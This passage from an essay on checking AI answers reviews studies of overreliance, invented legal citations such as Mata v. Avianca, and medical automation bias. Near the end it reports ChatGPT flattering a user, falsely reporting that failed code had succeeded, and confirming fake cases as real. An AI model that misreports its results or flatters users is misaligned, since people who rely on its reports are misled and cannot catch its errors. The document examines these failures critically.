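| GPT-6 Astra right | 308 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra wrong | 18 | 65 |

Suppose a user asks GPT-6 Astra and then checks the answer with DeepSeek. Before the check, the chance that GPT-6 Astra is wrong is 83/456, or 18%. If the two models always chose the same option when both were wrong, they would agree on 373 questions and be wrong on 65 of them, or 17%, so agreement would barely reduce the risk. If their errors were independent, agreement would reduce it to about 8%. The two models can also choose different wrong options, which would reveal some of the shared errors, but a tempting ordinary meaning makes this less likely.

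Disagreement between the two models would not have helped much either. In the 83 cases where only one was right, GPT-6 Astra was right 65 times. A user who always switched to the second model's answer would have done worse, but reading the source whenever the models disagreed would have caught 18 of GPT-6 Astra's errors.

Errors also overlapped on questions about the special vocabulary of Reddit communities. A weaker DeepSeek model was wrong on 70% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, compared with the 30% expected if their errors had been independent. Some of the overlap may come from hard questions or faulty answer keys, and Wu and Xiao cannot separate these causes from the missing definitions. Whatever the cause, two models that miss the same questions are poor checks on each other. This resembles Goldman's problem of the disciple who repeats the first expert's errors, except that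 neither model has copied the other.

A second model is more useful if it has different information. If the first model was given only one clause of a contract, giving the second the full contract would probably help more than choosing a model from another company.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

If the model's confidence is unreliable, other parts of the reply may still help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or two-option questions on surprising facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer that the researchers had prepared in advance with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and presented as coming from an AI system called Theta. Half the answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether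 each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People followed Theta's bare answers more often when they were wrong than when they were right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people first guess wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers. Sources raised reliance on right answers and lowered it on wrong ones, as a useful warning should.

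Sources alone gave the best overall score when Theta was right half the time. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, adding an explanation to the sources would be better once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Current models easily exceed that on many kinds of question. Showing both may therefore produce more right answers overall, but also lead people to accept more of the model's mistakes.

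Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and only 45 did so every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who click may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Most of those who clicked still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were real and tended to be accurate. Fake or irrelevant sources could easily make matters worse, since some participants found answers more credible just because they came with links.

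Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. One of the three, about Brazil, gave the answer "yes" but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, so Brazil has just under half. People followed the wrong answer 70% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83% when it didn't. With only three such explanations, the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

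Checking for contradictions is one of the few tests a novice can apply to the reply itself, and here it took only simple division. Most participants still missed the contradiction or went along with the answer anyway. The test also misses every error that is consistent with the rest of the reply. For example, an answer about the distributor's duties that used the ordinary meaning of "Trademarks" throughout would not contradict itself.

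### What warnings on the screen cost

Developers could build warnings into the interface so that users don't have to look for them. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of doing this with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, with a bonus for accuracy. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes good and sometimes bad.

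One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. For a third group, the interface highlighted words the model had given a low probability. The last group received guidance on how to think about the question but had to work out the recommended answer themselves.

The warnings reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected more good advice, so in most cases they got no better at telling good advice from bad. Only the disclaimer improved this, and only on the logic questions. Holding back the answer made people better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting changed people's reliance least and worsened their opinion of the advice.

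Highlighting may have done poorly because a low probability for a word doesn't mean the claim is doubtful. The model may have split the probability between two ways of saying the same thing. It may also have given a high probability to every word of a false claim, leaving nothing to highlight. In some conditions, participants' confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to rely on the advice, so their confidence was not a good guide either.

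Whether a warning is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is right and how much harm a mistake does. For example, a disclaimer might lead users to reject an extra 20% of wrong answers and an extra 10% of right ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, then for every 1,000 answers the disclaimer prevents 20 mistakes but leads users to reject 90 more right answers. The disclaimer is worthwhile only if a mistake does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

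As the model improves, the same disclaimer becomes harder to justify. At 98% accuracy it would prevent 4 mistakes and waste 98 right answers, so to be worthwhile, a mistake would have to do almost 25 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Users may also stop reading a warning that appears on every reply and is nearly always unnecessary. Sources partly avoid this problem because a user can open them when a decision matters and ignore them otherwise.

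## Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers are better placed than most users to check a language model's answers, because they can look up any court decision it cites and usually have the training to understand it. But lawyers have repeatedly filed documents citing decisions that a model made up. *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (Castel, 2023), the order fining two New York lawyers and their firm, describes the best-known example in detail.

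Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had filed it after the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had only practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions. He used ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine".

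Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy" ("tolled" means paused). ChatGPT did so without citing any cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", and it made some up. In all the prompts that the judge quotes, Schwartz asked for support for the argument, never whether it was right. He was not admitted to practise in the federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed and filed the document on 1 March 2023. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases.

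Avianca's lawyers noticed the problem within two weeks. They told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The judge searched too, failed to find several of the cases, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies.

The lawyers submitted excerpts from supposed court decisions that ChatGPT had generated. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began with a claim over the death of George Varghese and then described an Anish Varghese who had been refused a seat on a flight. Another cited itself as a precedent. A careful reader without legal training could have spotted both problems. The clerk of the appeals court named in *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not genuine, and its citation led to a different case.

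Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT replied that they were real and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first statement suggested that ChatGPT had reassured him before he submitted the cases or the copies. In his second, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected the answer. Either way, the reply was poor evidence, because a model that has invented a case may also confirm that it exists. Searching the databases it named would have shown whether the cases were real.

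Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after their opponents and the court had questioned them.

### What the count of incidents shows

Damien Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs a free database of court decisions.

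Judges have become less patient with invented cases. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a decision in which the judge wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of what the lawyer had asked for, since an argument can be right even if some of the cases cited for it are fake.

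Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November, a pace that would bring the fourth quarter to about 200. He largely credits better AI models for the fall, but the latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions. In the spring he told Scientific American for its article *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that the number had levelled off at around 350 to 400 a quarter, but the first quarter's total is now 462.

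The count doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 American incidents with 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023, or roughly one in 41,000. But nobody knows how many of those 40 million cases involved AI, and the count leaves out invented cases that nobody caught. It also depends on how many people use AI and how carefully they check its output. If models invented half as many cases but twice as many people filed their output unchecked, the count would stay about the same.

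*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured the error rate directly by giving 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and looking up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were fake with early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a document with 20 citations would contain at least one fake about 22% of the time at the lowest rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's rate. Current models may do better, but these results show that a newer model is not always safer.

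### Real cases that do not support the point

A person who knows no law can check whether a case exists by typing its citation into a free website. Checking whether a real case supports an argument requires reading it and understanding what the court decided. The filing in *Mata* failed both checks. Schwartz did confirm that two of ChatGPT's cases existed, but Castel notes that only one of the real decisions cited in the filing fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other partly supported its point.

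Legal research companies tried to prevent invented cases by having software retrieve real documents and give them to the model before it answers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three such products with 202 questions in spring 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

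Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately with proper support, and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%. A third product, Ask Practical Law AI, also hallucinated on about 17%, but gave incomplete answers or no answer to more than 60%. The researchers chose difficult questions to test the companies' claims, so these figures don't measure error rates in everyday use. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database.

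Many of the errors would have passed a check that the cited case exists. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI described a rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. In a case about the online game Second Life, Westlaw's tool reported that the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights. Those words appear in the decision, so someone who only searched the text for them would have wrongly confirmed the answer, but the judge was describing an announcement by the company being sued.

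Westlaw's tool also sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software withheld citations to cases marked as overruled but left in the statements based on them. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad law removed the citation that would have led a reader to the error.

Hicks lists what catches each kind of mistake. The last column adds what the person checking has to know.

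| Mistake | What catches it | What the checker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free citation lookup | How to copy a citation |
| The case does not support the point | Reading the decision | How to tell the court's ruling from the arguments it describes |
| A later court has overturned it | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | Whether the later ruling affects this point |
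| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the case | The law, the facts and what the client needs |

Even an accurate quotation from a current rule can mislead. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether they have 30 days to appeal a federal civil judgment in a case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The usual limit is 30 days, but it is 60 when a federal agency is a party. Someone who looked up the rule and stopped reading at the first limit would wrongly conclude that 30 days was correct.

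Experts can find these judgements difficult too. People with legal training graded the answers in the 2024 test as accurate, incomplete or a hallucination. When a fourth person with legal training independently re-marked 48 of them, the two grades matched 85% of the time.

Legal research tools have since improved, though the tests are hard to compare. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions from American law firms to three legal products and ChatGPT. All four scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and their answers were more accurate, better sourced and better presented than those of a group of lawyers working without AI. The legal products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. But neither Westlaw nor LexisNexis took part, and companies could withdraw before publication, which may have made the results look better.

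Errors of the second kind still reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. Hicks also describes new research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points their client did not need to give up.

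AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real legal briefs and had models with access to legal databases look for them. With GPT-5, the system reliably found invented cases and caught 83% of misstated ones, but its overall scores imply that only about 40% of its warnings were correct. That share would probably be lower in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer than in the test, in which about a quarter of the citations were faulty. A lawyer would have to read the cases to tell which warnings are correct, but could start with those the system had flagged.

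### Why the lawyers did not look

Schwartz looked up *Varghese* and could not find it. He told the court that he had thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed," because it had never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. The judge did not fully believe him, and found that he had avoided confirming what he had strong reason to suspect.

His explanation still shows how a mistaken idea of the advisor can make a warning look harmless. If a database contains 60% of real decisions, a search will fail for 40% of real cases and all invented ones, so a failed search multiplies the odds that a case is invented by only 1/0.4 = 2.5. If the database contains 99% of real decisions, a failed search multiplies those odds by 100. With the 99% database, someone who initially put the chance of invention at 1 in 1,000 would raise it to about 9% after one failed search and, if the gaps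 in the database are random, to about 91% after a second case was missing. Avianca's lawyers had listed seven missing cases, which should have changed the mind of even someone who started with great faith in ChatGPT.

LoDuca relied on Schwartz's record, which would have been reasonable in a state-court case. But he knew that Schwartz did not practise in federal court, so the record was little evidence of Schwartz's competence on this question. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury, but neither his signature nor the one on the banking expert Rowe's declaration meant that the signer had done the checking.

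Lawyers caught more recently have often blamed a lack of time, which is a weak excuse for not checking whether a case exists. At the lowest error rate Liu and colleagues measured, about one in 81 citations would be fake. Looking up all 81 at a minute each would take less than an hour and a half, and could spare the lawyer a fine and a public reprimand. Lack of time better explains not reading the cases. Reading all 81 at 20 minutes each would take 27 hours, which could cancel out the time saved by using AI.

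A lawyer may also not realise that an answer came from AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a non-existent case to the High Court, apparently from an AI response to an internet search. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, in which two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

Warnings help only a little. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again and then did so in the next sentence. Scientific American also describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT makes mistakes when summarising academic sources and doing complex mathematics. The warned students checked the summaries more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked the mathematics. Some said they already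 trusted AI with mathematics or had too little time to check.

### How far a lookup can replace legal knowledge

A client with no legal training can use a free lookup to catch an invented case that a lawyer missed. But finding a case in the lookup shows almost nothing about whether it supports the argument. If 5 of 100 citations are invented, 10 are real but misused and 85 are sound, removing the invented ones leaves 10 misused citations out of 95, or about 10.5%. If research tools stop inventing cases but continue to misuse real ones, every citation will pass the lookup, and finding the remaining errors will require a reader who understands the law.

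The client can make that reader's job easier by asking for the exact passage that supports each important point and asking whether it states the court's own ruling. In court, the opposing side also has a reason to read the sources, and in *Mata* this exposed both kinds of error. Someone who privately asks a chatbot whether they can break a lease has no opponent to check the answer before they act on it.

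## Patients and doctors advised by AI systems

People ask chatbots privately about their health, often without knowing which details are relevant. Doctors consult similar systems about their patients. Researchers have tested AI advice on members of the public, medical students, nurses, trainee radiologists and experienced specialists, so medicine is a good field for seeing how much knowing the subject helps.

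### What people leave out when they describe their symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios in which they had a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from hay fever to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each case. Participants chose one of five responses and named the conditions behind their choice. Some were helped by GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

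When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people with a model, but was better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times as high, which means that a little under half of the group did so.

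Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, far less often than when they had the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. About half of the models' relevant suggestions were missing from the participants' final answers.

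Participants were poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models raised an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Comparing participants with the models alone may be a little unfair, since an answer counted as right if any condition in it was relevant, and the models may have listed more conditions than participants did.

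Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Knowing this helps a patient give an advisor the right facts, and it is a separate skill from judging the advisor's answer. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient who knew no medicine, 60.7% of the answers included a relevant condition. The advisors were the same, so much of the shortfall with real people probably came from how those people described the problem and used the replies.

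Some mistakes came from the models. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a brain haemorrhage. A model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. Neither saw the other's reply, but someone who asked again in a new conversation might have noticed the contradiction. One participant held back a detail and later used it to test the conditions the model suggested. That takes no medical training, but it's risky when the model needs the detail to recognise an emergency.

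Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and newer models are better at this. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which judged urgency correctly 63.6% of the time in a constrained format and 70.1% in a more natural one. One of the test prompts told the model to choose an answer even if it would normally ask questions first, but patients need it to ask those questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a worse result for the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, which recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. Neither test involved real users, and Bean and colleagues found that tests without people poorly predicted how people would do.

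### A friendly tone and a false claim

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, examined whether people recognise false health information. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it a ready-made question and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

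People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that this style made people less likely to see the assistant as a mere machine that lacks human judgement. But developers can give true and false answers the same friendly tone.

The researchers also gave some people a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, required others to press it, and showed a third group only a small warning icon. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to press the button did. Trust fell only among people who pressed it, and the icon alone did not lower trust. Checking this way requires very little medical knowledge, because the tool looks up the evidence.

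The people who most need an optional check may still skip it. Yazan (2026) found that whether people verified an answer depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on anything about the answer. Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but an ordinary web search did not. Without a check, lay readers have little basis for judging an answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated AI answers of low accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors.

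### How much experience protects doctors

Doctors can reject some wrong advice because they can interpret the evidence themselves. To measure this ability, researchers have deliberately given wrong AI advice to doctors with different amounts of training.

The best-known study is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography*, from 2023. In it, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

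Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test with 20 residents, who are doctors still training as radiologists. Half were in their first three years, and the others were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging. The residents read written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk.

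| Who judged the cases | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 |
| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |
| Written cases, next step for the patient: early residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32 |
| Written cases, next step for the patient: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1 |

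With the mammograms, experience reduced the fall by almost two fifths, but the most experienced radiologists still misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. With the written cases, the advanced residents were hardly affected. One likely reason is that a written report already describes the findings, whereas a radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find them. The errors in the written cases were also large, with false risk estimates that differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each group had ten residents, so some of the difference may also come from the individuals.

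The advanced residents noticed that the numbers were implausible. They rated their confidence in the false estimates at a median of 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, while early residents gave a median of 3. The consequences were worst when the AI gave a low risk for a cancer. In those cases, early residents recommended the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was sound.

These falls overstate the damage. As with the puzzles, a better comparison is with people who have no advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI, including scans on which the AI falsely reported a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 with the AI's false alarm. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately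 experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

So on these scans the inexperienced readers were as good as the experts when they worked alone, but they lacked the ability, or perhaps the confidence, to keep to a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it. Three readers at each level is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a test of unaided skill may not show who will give way to wrong advice.

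Other studies confirm that medical training reduces the problem but does not reliably remove it. In *Do as AI say*, doctors at all levels of expertise often failed to reject wrong advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person. Those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with advice. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points.

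People don't always reject advice they doubt. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts these participants with 223 dermatologists in an earlier study, who mostly relied on their own judgement rather than on AI.

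A doctor whose diagnosis matches an AI system's wrong suggestion may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. In some, an assistant running on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestions agreed with them 55.8% of the time, while doctors who could not see them reached the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time. The advice might have caused this 17-point difference, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

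The assistant also helped the doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with it and 62.3% without it, although at least one of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. Unlike in the study by Bean and colleagues, the AI's input came from a conversation led by someone who knew what to ask.

### Explanations, references and warnings

Lay people tend to accept an answer more readily when it is explained, even if the answer is wrong. A specialist can check the explanation against the case. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 American radiologists averaging 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real patients from scans and short descriptions, either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The ranges in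 the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was sound.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (may be chance) |
| List of five, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (may be chance) |
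| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The list of five diagnoses misled radiologists the most, which is surprising because listing several diagnoses is standard medical practice and might seem more cautious. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes people feel that nothing is missing, so they stop looking for other diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning worked best, partly because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. On cases where the quality of the advice was the same in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

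Supporting references may make even doctors less critical of a language model's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered questions alone and then with a language model. They switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong. When the advice included a supporting reference, they adopted right answers more often (77% compared with 34%) but resisted wrong ones less often (35% compared with 92%).

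The doctors themselves judged whether a reference supported the answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to say that it did. But specialists can still be misled by a wrong answer when its reference seems to fit.

These doctors told right advice from wrong better than people usually do. Their switching rates, 64.3% towards right answers and 35.4% towards wrong ones, give a *d*′ of about 0.74, compared with 0.43 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. That raises the chance of picking the right one of two pieces of advice from 62% to about 70%. The improvement is modest, and the tasks differ too much to measure precisely what medical training adds.

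Warnings can help even doctors who have been trained to use AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with this training six cases, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they were free to consult or ignore. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher in diagnostic reasoning than the others.

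The ratings averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families, so a patient could read the light as easily as a doctor. But the light probably did better in the test than it would in practice, because the researchers had added the errors deliberately and the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones, whereas models often share real errors. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much the wrong advice lowered the doctors' scores.

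### Forming a view before seeing the advice

People who write down their own answer before seeing the advice will at least notice if the two disagree. Anyone can do this without medical knowledge, but a doctor who has already formed a firm opinion may resist correct advice as well as wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a first idea, but had little effect afterwards.

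Using AI doesn't always make diagnosis less accurate. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors got the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, though doctors working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

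A patient's first opinion is also limited by what the patient knows. People in every group of the study by Bean and colleagues tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was, so a patient who sticks to a first impression despite a chatbot's advice may stay at home with an emergency. It would be safer to seek medical help if either the patient's own judgement or the chatbot's advice suggests that the problem is urgent, though this would lead to some unnecessary visits.

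A user who has already formed a view should leave it out of the question they ask the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared the diagnoses that a model gave from a case alone with those it gave after reading a clinician's good or poor suggestions. The clinician's input could steer the model toward either accurate or harmful recommendations. A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis therefore learns little from the model's agreement, much as Goldman's novice learns nothing from a disciple's agreement. Some participants in the study by Bean and colleagues also included their own suspicions in their questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?"

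### When a doctor overrides a better model

Rejecting correct advice is also a danger. Language models often diagnose written cases better than doctors do, so a doctor who overrides the model can easily make the result worse. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues.

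The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning show how this can happen. GPT-4 was right in 80 of every 100 cases, and the radiologists rejected between five and seven of those correct diagnoses. They also rejected about 14 of its 20 wrong ones. GPT-4 still scored higher than they did, so they can have found the right diagnosis in at most about half of those 14 cases, even though they knew enough medicine to reject the wrong one.

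The mammography study gives a similar result. Copying the AI on all 40 test images would have given the right answer 70% of the time. The very experienced radiologists scored about 71% and the inexperienced ones about 62%. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and the radiologists had reacted to each suggestion as they did in the study, they would have scored about 80% and 77%. Experience would then add less than four points, and both groups would do far worse than the AI. Some of their disagreements may have been harmless, since neighbouring categories on the scale can lead to similar treatment.

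Good advice can help beginners a great deal. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the right diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), however, reviews evidence that experts often discount recommendations better than their own, and that experienced radiologists who dismiss AI advice are more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis.

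Whether a doctor's judgement improves on the model's therefore depends on how often the model is right when the two disagree. The doctors who switched to right answers 64.3% of the time and resisted wrong ones 64.6% of the time would end up right in about 64% of the disagreements where one side was right, regardless of how often that side was the model. Letting them decide would give better results than always following the model if the model were right in 50% of those disagreements, but worse results if it were right in 80%.

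These trials don't settle what should happen in a clinic, because a written case gives the model everything relevant. A doctor with a real patient can see that the patient is pale, feel where it hurts, or learn that the patient stopped taking a medicine last week. An override based on such a fact deserves more weight than one based on a general impression. The doctor or the patient can also test it easily by giving the model the fact and seeing whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation stays the same and the decision can wait, another doctor can look at the case before hearing either opinion.

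## Long conversations that go wrong: when to start again and when to change advisor

A language model can't give an independent second opinion within one conversation, because it reads its own earlier replies each time it writes a new one. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether a mathematical discovery they had made together was real, and each time it reassured him. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, follows the conversation through its transcript. The conversation took up 300 hours over three weeks, and ChatGPT's replies came to more than a million words.

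The conversation began with a question about pi. Brooks remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". It then described his vague idea about numbers that change over time as revolutionary. Brooks, who had not finished high school, was sceptical. According to Futurism, he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional, and ChatGPT answered, "Not even remotely crazy." It also listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

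Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs that were supposed to use the theory to crack the encryption that protects payments. The first programs were real, but when they made little progress, ChatGPT falsely reported success. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, noticed that it mixed the technical meanings of mathematical terms with looser ones. Brooks could not see this because he did not know the technical meanings, and he also lacked the expertise to see that the programs had failed.

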